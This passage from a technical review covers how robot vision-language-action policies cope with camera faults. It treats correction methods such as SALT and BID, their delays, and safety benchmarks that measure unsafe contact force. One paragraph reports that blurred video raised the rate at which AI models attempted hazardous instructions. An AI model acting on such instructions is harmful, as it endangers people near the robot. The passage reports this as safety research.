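If CRT's repairs are memorised, they could fail badly when an object is somewhere else. CRT might draw a mug in its usual place while the real one stands 10 centimetres away, and the policy would reach for the drawing. Without the repair, the policy would see a black square but no false object. LIBERO's objects start in similar places in every attempt, so the test can't distinguish a correct repair from a memorised one. Moving the target behind the square would distinguish them.

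The test faults also match the training faults exactly, and the scenes come from the same tasks. The scores are therefore not evidence of performance on faults absent from training, such as lens flare, or with real cameras.

### Editing out distractions

Sometimes the camera works properly, but irrelevant objects or an unfamiliar background mislead the policy. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, developed BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA") for this case:

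1. GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, receives the first image and lists the objects and background areas that don't matter for the instruction.
2. A segmentation model finds the pixels that belong to each one.
3. Software blurs one irrelevant object at a time, or adds noise to one background area, and measures how much the policy's predicted movements change.
4. If blurring an object changes the movements by 2 millimetres or more on average, an image editor removes the object and fills the gap. For a background area, the limit is 1 millimetre and the software paints the area a neutral colour.

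Step 3 matters because every edit leaves traces in the image. Hancock and colleagues tested Octo, a small policy with 93 million parameters, on a real arm that had to put a carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 67% of attempts in a tidy scene and much less often with five extra objects on the table. BYOVLA restored the original rate, but removing all irrelevant objects from the image did not. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training recordings contained clutter, so an image without any was unlike the training data.

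OpenVLA succeeded on every attempt in a tidy scene, but its success rate fell by about 40 percentage points when distractions were added. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 of those points, as did the version that edited everything. With only 15 attempts per condition, a gain of that size could be due to chance. GPT-4o often missed some of the lids on the stove, so they stayed in the image. Removing the target object would be a worse error, because the policy would have nothing to grasp.

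BYOVLA is poorly suited to camera faults. Noise or blur affects the whole image, including the target, so altering irrelevant regions cannot remove it. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, which included many such faults, BYOVLA raised π0's average success by less than two points.

### Choosing among predicted chunks

A flow-matching policy can produce several different chunks from one image by starting from different random numbers. *Bidirectional Decoding*, or BID (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024), scores each candidate in two ways to choose a better chunk without changing the image or the policy.

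The backward score measures how well the candidate agrees with the previous chunk over the steps that both cover:

B = Σ ρʲ · ‖a_j − â_j‖,

where a_j is the candidate's command for shared step j, counted from 0, â_j is the previous chunk's command for the same step, and ρ is below 1, so later steps count less. With ρ = 0.5, a candidate that differs by 2 millimetres at each of three steps scores 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5.

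Selecting only for agreement with the previous plan could perpetuate a bad one, so BID also uses a forward score. This score favours candidates that are close to the policy's other predictions and far from those of a weaker copy of the policy saved early in training. BID executes the candidate with the lowest total score.

Liu and colleagues designed BID for moving objects. On a real arm that had to pick up a cup as someone pulled it along by a string, BID succeeded twice as often as the other methods. They didn't test degraded images, but Lee and colleagues did. They ran SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-Long and applied motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass distortion or fog to the images from both cameras, starting 30% to 70% of the way through each attempt. BID raised average success from 43.9% to 46.0% for SmolVLA and from 58.7% to 63.1% for GR00T.

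Selecting among sampled action chunks can help only if at least one of them is good. If a blurred image shifts all 16 candidates towards the wrong place, even the best one misses. A regression policy such as OpenVLA-OFT produces the same chunk every time for a given input, so BID has no alternatives to select from.

### Training on the unexecuted plan

Lee and colleagues' own method, SALT (Self-supervised Adaptation from Leftover Trajectories), also uses the overlap between chunks, but uses it to retrain the policy while the robot works.

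Suppose the policy predicts six commands at a time and the robot executes three before the policy predicts again. The first chunk covers steps 1 to 6, and the robot executes steps 1 to 3. Then someone switches off the light. The policy receives a dark image and predicts steps 4 to 9. Steps 4 to 6 now have two sets of commands, one predicted from a clean image and one from a dark image.

SALT treats the older commands as correct and trains the policy to produce them from the dark image. The adjusted policy then predicts steps 4 to 9 again, and the robot executes the new steps 4 to 6. The new commands for steps 7 to 9 become the training target at the next replan. Adjusting the policy is harder than executing the old commands directly, but it lets the robot continue past the three steps those commands cover.

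The update uses the policy's normal flow-matching loss. In the notation used earlier for π0, with the old commands Y in place of a recorded chunk, the loss is

L = ‖M ⊙ (v(Y_τ, o) − (Y − z))‖²,

where z is again random noise and M is 1 for the steps that both chunks cover and 0 for the rest. In practice the overlap is 42 of 50 commands for SmolVLA and 8 of 16 for GR00T.

SALT adjusts a very small part of the network: 2,560 singular values in SmolVLA or 24,576 in GR00T. Each singular value sets how strongly a layer passes on one combination of its inputs, and SALT can lower it by at most 14% or raise it by at most 16%. SALT takes five training steps per replan, and the policy returns to its original parameters before each new attempt.

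### The gate

Nobody tells the system when a disruption begins, so a gate decides when to start training. For each image token i, it calculates how much the token has changed since the previous replan,

d_i = 1 − cos(F_i, F′_i),

where F_i and F′_i are the current and previous tokens and cos is 1 if they point in the same direction. It subtracts the typical change in clean runs and divides by the typical spread. If a token usually changes by 0.02 with a spread of 0.01, a change of 0.07 counts as 5. Negative values count as 0, and values above 10 count as 10. The gate opens when the average over all tokens exceeds a threshold set from 20 clean runs, and it stays open until the attempt ends.

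The gate is an unreliable detector. It opens in 26.5% of SmolVLA's clean attempts and 12.5% of GR00T's. GR00T's gate also misses most cases of motion blur and fog, though these lower GR00T's success rate by only a few percentage points. The false alarms do little harm because training on a clean plan with a clean image barely changes the policy. The gate mainly saves computing time. When Lee and colleagues removed it and adapted SmolVLA at every replan, the policy succeeded in 54.5% of attempts with corrupted images, slightly more than with the gate, and in 69.5% with clean images.

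### Results with corrupted images

Each score for corrupted images in the table is an average over 1,000 attempts. ActMAD, a method from image recognition, adjusts the visual encoder so that the means and variances of its activations match those for clean images.

| Method | SmolVLA, clean (%) | SmolVLA, corrupted (%) | GR00T N1.7, clean (%) | GR00T N1.7, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged policy | 71.5 | 43.9 | 81.5 | 58.7 |
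| ActMAD | 74.5 | 44.5 | 82.0 | 60.4 |
| BID | 69.5 | 46.0 | 82.0 | 63.1 |
| Self-training | 71.0 | 42.9 | 82.0 | 56.8 |
| SALT | 70.5 | 53.2 | 82.0 | 66.0 |

SALT helps most where perturbations have reduced the policy's success most. It raises SmolVLA's success from 25% to 43% under Gaussian blur, but only from 56.5% to 58.5% under glass distortion. On the three easier LIBERO suites, the average gains are smaller, about five points for SmolVLA and two for GR00T. In one case, GR00T on LIBERO-Spatial with Gaussian blur, SALT lowers success from 87% to 81%.

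Self-training is the most informative comparison. It uses the same gate, parameters and number of training steps as SALT, but its target is the action chunk the policy just predicted from the corrupted image. Self-training slightly lowers success for both policies, so extra training alone doesn't explain SALT's gain, and the target has to contain information missing from the corrupted image.

Lee and colleagues tried other targets with SmolVLA. Two of the figures below follow from their counts of attempts won and lost against SALT.

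| Training target | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 43.9 |
| Plan from another clean attempt at the same task | 43.2 |
| Previous chunk with its commands in a different order | 41.1 |
| Unexecuted part of the previous chunk (SALT) | 53.2 |
| Prediction from a clean copy of the current image | 56.9 |

A working robot has no clean copy of the current image, so 56.9% is roughly the upper limit for this kind of update. SALT comes within four points of that limit. The timing also has to be right, because shifting the old plan by only four commands removes the whole benefit.

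The improvement also builds up over several replans. Success is only 45.5% if SALT trains once, when the gate opens, and 45.0% if it trains at every replan but restarts from the original parameters each time.

It is less clear why SALT still reaches 48.9% success when it skips the update at the first corrupted replan and makes all the later ones, since the targets then come from chunks planned with corrupted images. Training successive chunks to agree may by itself steady the motion, much as BID's backward score does. But the same kind of training barely helps when the images are corrupted from the start, so agreement between chunks can't be the full explanation.

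### Lights off and a covered camera

Lee and colleagues also tested SALT on an SO-101 arm running SmolVLA, with an overhead camera and a wrist camera. The robot had to put two toy cats in cups, put a block in a drawer and close it, or stack blocks. About 30% of the way through a task, they blurred both images or added fog digitally, switched off the room lights, or put a mesh over the overhead camera.

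Each attempt received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for completed steps. SALT raised the average score from 0.49 to 0.61 overall, from 0.46 to 0.61 under digital faults, and from 0.51 to 0.62 under physical faults.

Complete successes were much rarer. Across all tasks and faults, the unchanged policy finished 21 of 240 attempts and SALT finished 47. That gain is too large to be chance, but SALT recovered only part of the loss, since the unchanged policy finished 30 of 60 attempts without any fault. When the lights went off during block stacking, no method made meaningful progress.

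For the physical faults, the robot paused for three seconds while someone flipped the switch or placed the mesh. This gave the camera's automatic exposure time to settle, which it would not have if a light failed while the arm was moving.

### Adapting towards a wrong plan

SALT assumes that the old plan is still correct. If someone moves the mug just as the light goes out, the unused commands lead to its old position, and SALT trains the policy to go there. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that SALT can't correct for moved objects or changed goals. SALT also trains the policy to miss the mug if it was about to miss before the fault began.

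After the first update, the targets come from the adjusted policy, so small errors could grow from one replan to the next. The simulations showed little sign of this. When the fault began 10% of the way through an attempt, SALT trained at an average of 44 replans, and its gain was the largest of any starting time, from 33.5% to 50.0%. However, no objects moved unexpectedly in those scenes, and such movement is the condition most likely to make an old plan wrong.

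### Feedback from outcomes, progress and later images

Methods that don't reuse an old plan need another source of feedback. Image recognition methods often use entropy minimisation, which makes the network more certain of its own predictions. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models*, point out that this can reinforce errors. If a corrupted image leads the policy to give a wrong action 60% probability and the right one 40%, greater certainty pushes the wrong action's probability towards 100%.

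Their method, PDF, waits for the result of the whole attempt. A small added network adjusts the scores that OpenVLA gives to its action tokens, while OpenVLA itself stays unchanged. After each attempt, the added network learns from a loss based on

−(r − b) · log π,

where r is the result, b is a reference level and π is the probability of the chosen action. With r = 1 for success, r = 0 for failure and b = 0.5, success makes the chosen actions more likely in future and failure makes them less likely. PDF also shows OpenVLA altered copies of each image, more of them when its prediction is uncertain, and takes a majority vote.

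PDF raised OpenVLA's average success on clean LIBERO from 69% to 77%. On LIBERO-Object, voting without learning from results lowered success from plain OpenVLA's 64% to 50%, while the full method raised it to 72%. Zang and colleagues did not test blur or sensor noise. The feedback arrives too late to rescue the attempt it comes from, and something has to judge whether that attempt succeeded. The method would therefore suit a lasting fault, such as a scratched lens on a robot that repeats one task, better than a passing shadow.

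TT-VLA gets its feedback during the attempt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use a separate pretrained model to estimate how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 1. If the estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.35 after a command, the reward is 0.05, and the policy becomes more likely to choose similar commands. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 40.8% to 42.9% under weaker image noise, and from 30.0% to 31.3% under stronger noise. The gain was larger, from 36.3% to 42.9%, when an object moved during the attempt, a case SALT can't handle. The progress estimate also depends on the camera, so TT-VLA could reward the wrong movement if the image is bad enough.

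Some policies predict a future image before they choose an action, which gives them a training target without an extra model. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the predicted image with the later camera image and trains a small part of the Mantis policy to reduce the difference. Bad robot movements can also cause a difference, so the method uses only moments when several sampled actions agree closely.

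On LIBERO-Plus, this raised Mantis's average success rate from 39.8% to 40.3%, but success under blur, fog or distortion fell by 1.1 points. A version already trained on perturbed scenes gained more, rising from 49.3% to 52.1%. A likely weakness is that a faulty camera also produces faulty targets, so if every image is blurred, the policy learns to predict blurred images, which doesn't necessarily improve its actions.

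### Added delay

All of these corrections take time, and the simulators stand still while the software computes.

| Method | Added or total computing time | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| CRT | 10–50 ms added per image | Pairs of damaged and clean images |
| BYOVLA | About 2 s, plus up to 3 s for GPT-4o, once per attempt | Nothing from the robot's own tasks except a few example images |
| BID | About 4.5 s in total per replan with SmolVLA, 3.4 s with GR00T | An early copy of the policy |
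| SALT | 0.56 s in total per updating replan with SmolVLA, 0.72 s with GR00T | 20 clean runs to set the gate |
| Park and colleagues' method | About 30% longer attempts | A policy that predicts future images |

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues call CRT's delay negligible because policies take hundreds of milliseconds. But π0 takes only 73 milliseconds, so another 50 would be a noticeable increase, though still well below the delays that harm most policies.

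BID's running time depends on its implementation. Liu and colleagues found that, with a small policy, generating 16 candidates took only twice as long as generating one, because the graphics card computed them in parallel. In tests by Lee and colleagues, BID took 34 times as long as a single SmolVLA prediction. That is about how long 32 separate predictions would take, 16 from the policy and 16 from its weaker copy, so a better implementation might be much faster.

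SALT's times were measured on an H200, a data-centre graphics card that few robots carry. Without SALT, SmolVLA needs 0.13 seconds per replan on that card. In the LIBERO tests, the robot executes eight commands between replans, which takes 0.4 seconds at 20 commands a second. A real arm using SALT with those settings would spend more than half its time waiting. Like a network delay, this matters mainly when something in the scene is moving. Executing more commands between replans reduces the share of time spent waiting, and on the real arm Lee and colleagues executed 25 at 30 a second.

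### Degradation from the first frame

SALT needs at least one plan made from clean images. When the fault was present from the first frame, SmolVLA succeeded in 32.5% of attempts without SALT and 32.9% with it. When the fault instead grew to full strength over eight replans, the earliest plans came from nearly clean images, and SALT raised success from 37.6% to 46.0%. It had to adapt at every replan to do this, since a gradual change may not open the gate.

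CRT can work from the first frame because it needs no earlier images from the same attempt, but it handles only the kinds of damage in its training pairs. PDF could learn from repeated failures, but the robot would have to go through those failures first.

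## How perception errors become unsafe motion

If a bad image goes undetected, the robot carries out whatever action the policy predicts from it. Whether the motion causes damage depends on the direction of the error, the speed of the arm and what is in its way.

### From a misjudged position to contact force

Suppose a robot is about to grasp a mug by closing its fingers 1.5 centimetres above the table. The third-person camera has tipped by 2°, so a mug 1 metre from the camera appears 3.5 centimetres from its true position. The fingers may close on air if the mug appears too high, or knock it over if it appears too far to one side. If it appears too low, the policy directs the fingertips to a point 2 centimetres below the table's surface.

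The table stops the fingers, but the commanded position is still below it. Many arm controllers act like a spring between the two positions, with a force of

F = K · x,

where K is the controller's stiffness and x is the distance between the commanded and actual positions. With K = 5,000 newtons per metre and x = 2 centimetres, the gripper presses on the table with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object. The next replan may command another 2 centimetres downwards. If the controller counts from the last commanded position, the force doubles to 200 newtons. If it counts from the arm's actual position, the force stays at 100.

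The impact comes before this steady push. When an arm with effective mass m hits a surface of stiffness k at speed v, the force peaks at about v · √(m · k), (π/2) · √(m/k) seconds after contact. An effective mass of 3 kg hitting a surface of stiffness 75 N/mm at 0.25 m/s produces a peak of about 119 N after 10 ms. A policy that sends 20 commands a second leaves 50 ms between them, so the impact can be over before the next command.

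### How a wrong movement differs from a wrong answer

A VLA policy normally has no output for reporting that an image is unusable. The action head of π0 turns any image, even a completely black one, into 50 motion commands. Those commands could in principle keep the arm still, but the policy would have to learn to do this from recordings in which the operator stopped because of a bad camera image, and operators who can see the table directly have little reason to stop.

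Failures are also hard to interpret when a policy gives no verbal answer. ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* describes a test of hazardous instructions that included MolmoAct2, a policy that turns images and instructions directly into motion. MolmoAct2 completed only 6 of 100 attempts, and the testers could not tell whether it had refused the others or tried and failed.

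Poor images can also hide what makes an instruction dangerous. In RoboSpoof, a test of five general-purpose AI models reported by ASCII.jp (2026), blurred video raised the rate at which models attempted hazardous instructions from 27% to about 88%.

Nobody can review 20 or 50 motion commands a second the way they can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it. Damage from force is also immediate, and a later correction does not undo it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated attempts against physical limits, including a contact force of 200 newtons. When an attempt on LIBERO exceeded that force, the excess typically lasted a single control step of 0.05 seconds, with little gradual build-up beforehand.

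Each wrong movement also changes the next image, for example by leaving the mug on its side, so the error can compound.

### The blind interval

A robot that executes eight commands at 20 a second moves for 0.4 seconds before it uses another image. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm travels 10 centimetres in that time. If someone reaches into its path just after the camera captures an image, the policy cannot respond until it gets the next image.

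An image is also already out of date when the robot starts to act on it, because of computing time and any network delay. If the arm keeps moving while the policy computes, the distance it can travel before a sudden change affects its motion is up to

d = v · (n/f + a),

where v is the arm's speed, n is the number of commands between replans, f is the number of commands per second, and a is the image's age when its chunk begins. The table applies this formula to systems described earlier, with the arm moving at 0.25 metres per second throughout.

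| Commands between replans | Time between replans (s) | Travel with no image age (cm) | Travel with images 73 ms old (cm) | Travel with images 250 ms old (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at 20 a second | 0.4 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 16.3 |
| 25 at 50 a second (π0 on faster robots) | 0.5 | 12.5 | 14.3 | 18.8 |
| 16 at 20 a second (π0 on the UR5e) | 0.8 | 20.0 | 21.8 | 26.3 |
| One second of commands (OpenVLA-OFT on two arms) | 1.0 | 25.0 | 26.8 | 31.3 |

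The 73 milliseconds is π0's computing time with three cameras. Run-time corrections can add to the image's age. With SmolVLA, SALT takes 0.56 seconds for each replan that includes an update, during which an arm at this speed would travel 14 centimetres unless it paused.

Arms usually slow down near an object, and at 5 centimetres per second an arm travels only 2 centimetres over eight commands. But this estimate holds only if the next image is usable. If glare spoils the images at five consecutive replans, 0.4 seconds apart, the robot acts on bad images for two seconds and, at 25 centimetres per second, could move half a metre. If the camera freezes, the same image is more out of date at each replan.

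### Black images and frozen images

In simulation, a frozen image is much more dangerous than a black one. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) made one camera at a time go black or freeze on the image from the moment the fault began. They tested π0.5 and GR00T on LIBERO tasks, training each policy both with and without proprioception. The table shows the results for π0.5 with proprioception when the fault lasted the whole attempt. The percentages are consistent with 150 attempts per condition.

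| Camera fault | Success (%) | Moved another object by over 2 cm (%) | Sustained force above 100 N (%) | Exceeded a joint's speed limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third-person image black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Third-person image frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist image black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrist image frozen | 0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

GR00T also moved unsafely more often when its wrist image was frozen than when it was black. With a frozen image, it applied sustained force (lasting at least five control steps in a row, or a quarter of a second at LIBERO's usual rate) in 28.0% of attempts and exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82.0%, compared with 3.3% for each when the image was black.

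The difference between frozen and black wrist images more likely comes from the direction of the movement commands over time than from their size. For π0.5, the average size was almost the same with a black wrist image (0.67) as with a frozen one (0.65). With a frozen image, the commands pointed almost exactly the same way as normal commands for the first 20 steps, but by steps 50 to 79 the directions were unrelated. If the image always shows a bowl 10 centimetres below the gripper, the policy may keep moving the gripper down after it has reached the table. A black image contains no such target, so the commands may partly cancel out.

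The risk also depends on when the fault begins. When it began after the gripper had closed, sustained force occurred in at most 2% of π0.5's attempts under any of the four faults. Most of the downward movement is over by then, which may be why a stale image is less likely to make the gripper press into the table.

The main danger at that stage is dropping the object. Suh and colleagues conclude that a black wrist image causes more drops than a frozen one, but for π0.5 with proprioception the difference was only six drops (4.0%) versus three (2.0%). Removing proprioception had a much clearer effect. With a black wrist image, it raised the drop rate to 28.7% for π0.5 and 42.7% for GR00T. The released LIBERO version of π0.5 does not use proprioception, so 28.7% may be a better guide to its behavior than 4.0%.

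π0.5 also controlled a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten attempts per condition. It succeeded every time with normal images, nine times with a black third-person image and five times with a frozen one. It never succeeded when the wrist-camera image was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black third-person image, the robot touched something other than the block, which never happened with normal images. The real arm did not consistently move closer to its joint limits when an image froze, so the simulated joint results may not transfer to other robots.

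### Separating safety from success

A success rate counts those two attempts as ordinary successes, so *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores safety separately. It includes 66 scenarios in the simulator RoboTwin, with five types of robot. Some add a hazard, such as hot cookware, to an ordinary task. Others set a limit on force or clearance, or require a safe order of steps, such as steadying a container before pouring from it.

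At every time step, software calculates a safety margin q for each hazard. For force, q is the allowed force minus the measured force. For a hot object, it is the robot's distance from the object minus the minimum safe distance. A negative margin is a violation, and a margin between 0 and a threshold ε is a warning. Each step adds a cost of

c = g(max(0, ε − q)),

where g is a function that increases with its input. The cumulative cost is the weighted sum over all steps and hazards.

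Suppose the gripper must stay 5 centimetres from a hot pan and the warning zone extends another 3 centimetres. At 6 centimetres, q is 1 and the cost is g(2). At 4 centimetres, q is −1, so the robot has violated the limit and the cost is g(4). A robot that stays in the warning zone can therefore accumulate a high cost without violating the limit.

An attempt can succeed or fail, with or without a violation, which gives four possible outcomes. An unsafe success reaches the goal but breaks a limit on the way. An unsafe failure breaks a limit and misses the goal. The table gives each outcome as a share of all attempts, and the last two columns can be calculated from the others.

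| Policy | Safe success (%) | Unsafe success (%) | Safe failure (%) | Unsafe failure (%) | Cost | Successes that were unsafe (%) | Failures that were unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 | 0.18 | 13 | 29 |
| RDT | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 | 0.29 | 25 | 43 |
| Diffusion Policy | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 | 0.34 | 29 | 48 |
| ACT | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 | 0.39 | 38 | 54 |

In Lyu and colleagues' tests, policies that succeed more often are also safer, and they conclude that safety depends on the same perception and control skills as success. Heat is the hardest hazard for both OpenVLA-OFT and ACT, probably because avoiding it requires precise control of distance. Tasks that only require a safe order of steps are the easiest.

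An attempt can count as a success even if the robot moves unsafely. In one attempt, a robot lifted a pot but spent 62% of the time in a warning zone or in violation of a limit. It was too close to a heat source for about 40% of the attempt, and although it never crossed the hard limit for heat, it did cross a clearance limit.

### Safety costs as images get worse

Lyu and colleagues tested five policies (π0.5, π0, OpenVLA-OFT, Diffusion Policy and ACT) under visual changes in ten of the scenarios. Level V0 uses the clean image, V1 changes the lighting, V2 changes the scene's appearance, and V3 shifts the viewpoint or blocks part of the view. V4 adds an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead the network. Each level keeps the changes from the levels below it. The physical scene stays the same, so any extra danger comes from how the policy responds to the images.

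V1 to V3 represent natural degradation, while V4 combines it with a deliberate attack. Lyu and colleagues report that safety costs rise before the rate of safe success collapses, and that deterioration is greatest at V3 and V4. They plot the results as curves without stating the value at each level, so the size of the effect from natural degradation is uncertain. Even so, the early rise in cost shows that success rates can stay fairly high while motion becomes less safe. Total success can look even better than safe success because it includes unsafe successes.

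*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports results on a similar test, but only one of its three settings involves manipulation, with a simulated mobile robot that has to fetch objects. The paper compares its method with SafeVLA, an earlier safety-training method separate from SafeVLA-Bench. The table shows SafeVLA's results, where success means reaching the goal with no violation.

| Images | Safe success (%) | Average safety cost per attempt |
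|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 34 | 8.98 |
| New colours | 31 | 15.1 |
| New lighting | 32 | 8.33 |
| Both | 30 | 12.66 |

New colours raise the cost by 68% but lower safe success by only three points. The extra cost probably comes mostly from attempts that were already failing or unsafe. New lighting doesn't raise the cost, and the cost is lower with both changes than with new colours alone. A visual change can therefore make a robot more dangerous without a matching drop in success, but these results don't show that it usually does.

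### Unsafe motion with clean images

SafeVLA-Bench measures how often policies are unsafe with undegraded images, which gives a baseline for measuring the harm from degraded ones. Fan and colleagues ran 18 policies on the standard LIBERO tasks, with 200 attempts per policy on each of the four suites. An attempt counts as unsafe if the robot breaks any limit that applies to the task. Besides the 200-newton force limit, the robot must not exceed a torque limit, hit itself, move another object by 5 millimetres, tilt a held object by 15° or let it slip by 2 centimetres. The benchmark drops limits that a task has to break, such as the tilt limit when a bottle goes into a wine rack.

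Fifteen of the 18 policies succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, yet 18% to 28% of their attempts were unsafe. These are the averages for the policies that recur in the research on degraded images:

| Policy | Success (%) | Unsafe attempts (%) | Unsafe successes (% of all attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.8 | 19.9 | 18.1 |
| π0.5 | 96.6 | 22.4 | 21.4 |
| UniVLA | 94.8 | 20.5 | 17.1 |
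| GR00T N1.7 | 94.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| π0 | 93.9 | 22.5 | 19.2 |
| SmolVLA | 73.2 | 27.1 | 11.9 |
| OpenVLA | 69.4 | 22.6 | 10.8 |

OpenVLA fails about nine times as often as π0.5 but is unsafe about as often. On the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, five policies tested under the same conditions had success rates from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of safe attempts ranged only from 48.9% to 52.0%. These results weaken Lyu and colleagues' suggestion that better policies are generally safer. Their scenarios place hazards where clumsy movements are likely to run into them, which may explain part of the difference in findings.

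The baseline share of unsafe attempts depends heavily on the limits. When Fan and colleagues relaxed them to 500 newtons, 5 centimetres and 30°, and doubled the torque limit, the average share on LIBERO fell from 21.9% to 5.1%. They warn that the simulator's brief force peaks may be inaccurate. Counting force only when it lasts at least two control steps lowers the range for the fifteen best policies to between 10% and 22%.

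Comparing rates of harm across studies is risky because studies can define harm differently and test different versions of the same policy. With clean images, π0.5 moved another object by more than 5 millimetres in 23.5% of attempts on LIBERO-Spatial in Fan and colleagues' study. Suh and colleagues' version moved one by more than 2 centimetres in 2.0% of attempts.

Some tasks also make violations hard to avoid. In one LIBERO task that involves turning a knob, even the safest policy broke a limit in 89.5% of its successful attempts. Training can prevent some other violations. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 to prefer safe successes over unsafe ones from the same starting position, which raised the share of safe attempts on LIBERO-Spatial from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. The success rate fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%.

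Policies perform much worse around obstacles, even with clean images. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 avoided collisions only 23.1% of the time on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with obstacles near the robot's path. Degraded images can't lower a collision avoidance rate much further when it is already this low.

### How many failures are harmless

A robot that misses a mug and grasps only air has failed at its task without breaking anything. If most failures under degraded images are like this, low success rates make the policy look more dangerous than it is.

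A policy can fail a task without moving unsafely. With black wrist images, π0.5 failed in nearly four out of five attempts, but it never applied sustained force above 100 newtons and seldom moved other objects. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, 71% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures involved no violation.

A small test on a real robot gave similar results. Fan and colleagues ran SmolVLA 40 times on an SO-101 arm with normal images and judged safety from video. In at least 8 of the 14 failures, the robot did not drop an object or let it slip, and no other objects visibly moved. The arm had no suitable force sensor, so the test could not detect excessive pressure.

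The larger simulated sample is less reassuring. Across 18,000 attempts on LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, Fan and colleagues found a violation in 58% of failures and 22% of successes. The gap is similar on LIBERO alone, where the averages imply violations in about 56% of failures and 19% of successes, so the harder kitchen tasks in RoboCasa-365 do not account for it.

But these figures do not show that failing at a task makes a robot dangerous. A failed attempt runs until the time limit, so it leaves more time for a violation than a quick success. A collision can also cause the failure, for example by knocking the target out of reach.

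The results suggest that the kind of fault matters more than the failure rate. A policy without a usable image may hesitate or miss, while one with a clear but outdated image can push towards the wrong place without hesitating. When the wrist-camera image was black, 21.3% of attempts succeeded and none involved sustained force. When it was frozen, no attempts succeeded and 36.0% involved sustained force. A moved camera also gives clear but false positions, so it might be closer to the frozen case, but none of these studies measured contact force when the camera's movement was the only fault.

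Whether a movement is harmless also depends on what surrounds the robot. The scenes in SafeVLA-Bench contain no people, so a gripper that swings through empty space breaks no limit. The same movement beside a worker could cause an injury.

### The shortage of combined measurements

Few studies measure physical harm when images are degraded. Lyu and colleagues, Suh and colleagues and *ShieldVLA* do, but the results from LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-MOR and Colosseum V2 are success rates. There is therefore little evidence on how often a robot hits something or presses too hard under most of the faults in those benchmarks, including noise, blur and compression.

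Researchers could score the safety of some existing simulated robustness tests without running the policy again. SafeVLA-Bench calculates its scores after an attempt has ended, from stored positions, contacts and forces. Researchers who did not save these measurements would have to repeat the attempts and record them. The scoring itself is fast: Fan and colleagues rescored 600 attempts in 1.3 seconds on one processor core.

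Measuring unsafe motion also matters when evaluating remedies, because a method that raises success can also increase harm. Suh and colleagues separately tested training policies with blacked-out cameras and replacing the faulty camera's features during use. Both methods improved success in some conditions, but in others they increased unintended contact or the movement of nearby objects. Most tests of augmentation, re-rendering and test-time adaptation would not detect such harm, because they count only completed tasks.

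## Detecting degraded vision and stopping safely

Software separate from the robot's policy can check for bad images, watch the policy for signs of trouble, or change the policy's commands before they reach the motors. Limits on speed and force still work when no camera provides a usable image.

### Checks on the image

Some camera faults are easy to detect without a neural network. Sensor noise makes every raw image slightly different, so two identical images in a row almost certainly mean the camera has frozen. This check takes little compute and targets the fault that did the most physical harm in the tests by Suh and colleagues. Time stamps reveal late images, and a count of pixels at 0 or 255 reveals a black frame or strong glare. Blur is harder to detect, because even an in-focus image of a plain white tablecloth has few sharp edges.

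None of these checks detects a bumped camera. To detect one, software can use the joint readings and the camera's recorded position to calculate where the gripper should appear in the third-person image, then compare that with where it does appear. With a focal length of 300 pixels, turning the camera by 2° shifts the gripper about 10 pixels from its expected position.

Image checks do not measure how much a fault affects the policy. TBD-VLA tolerates blur that makes π0.5 fail almost every time, so the same sharpness threshold can't suit both policies.

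### Detectors that watch the policy

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two signs of trouble. One is an unusual internal state. Their software records the features just before the policy's output layer for all the training data, then measures how far the current features f are from the average μ:

d = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where Σ describes how the features normally vary together. For a single feature with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 3.5 gives d = (1.5 / 0.5)² = 9.

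The other sign is that successive action chunks differ on the steps they both cover, the same overlap that SALT uses for training. The software divides the difference by the range of the planned movement, since a 1-centimetre mismatch matters more during a slow, precise motion. It then keeps a running average, giving each new value a weight of 10%. It raises an alarm when either score exceeds a limit set from successful attempts.

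They tested the detector on LIBERO-Plus. The table shows the results for π0.5, with the false alarm rates calculated from the published scores.

| Suite | Failures detected (%) | Successful attempts with a false alarm (%) | Alarms that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 94.1 | 8.9 | 54.8 |
| Object | 77.5 | 11.1 | 48.1 |
| Goal | 88.9 | 6.5 | 78.7 |
| Long | 88.9 | 14.3 | 64.8 |

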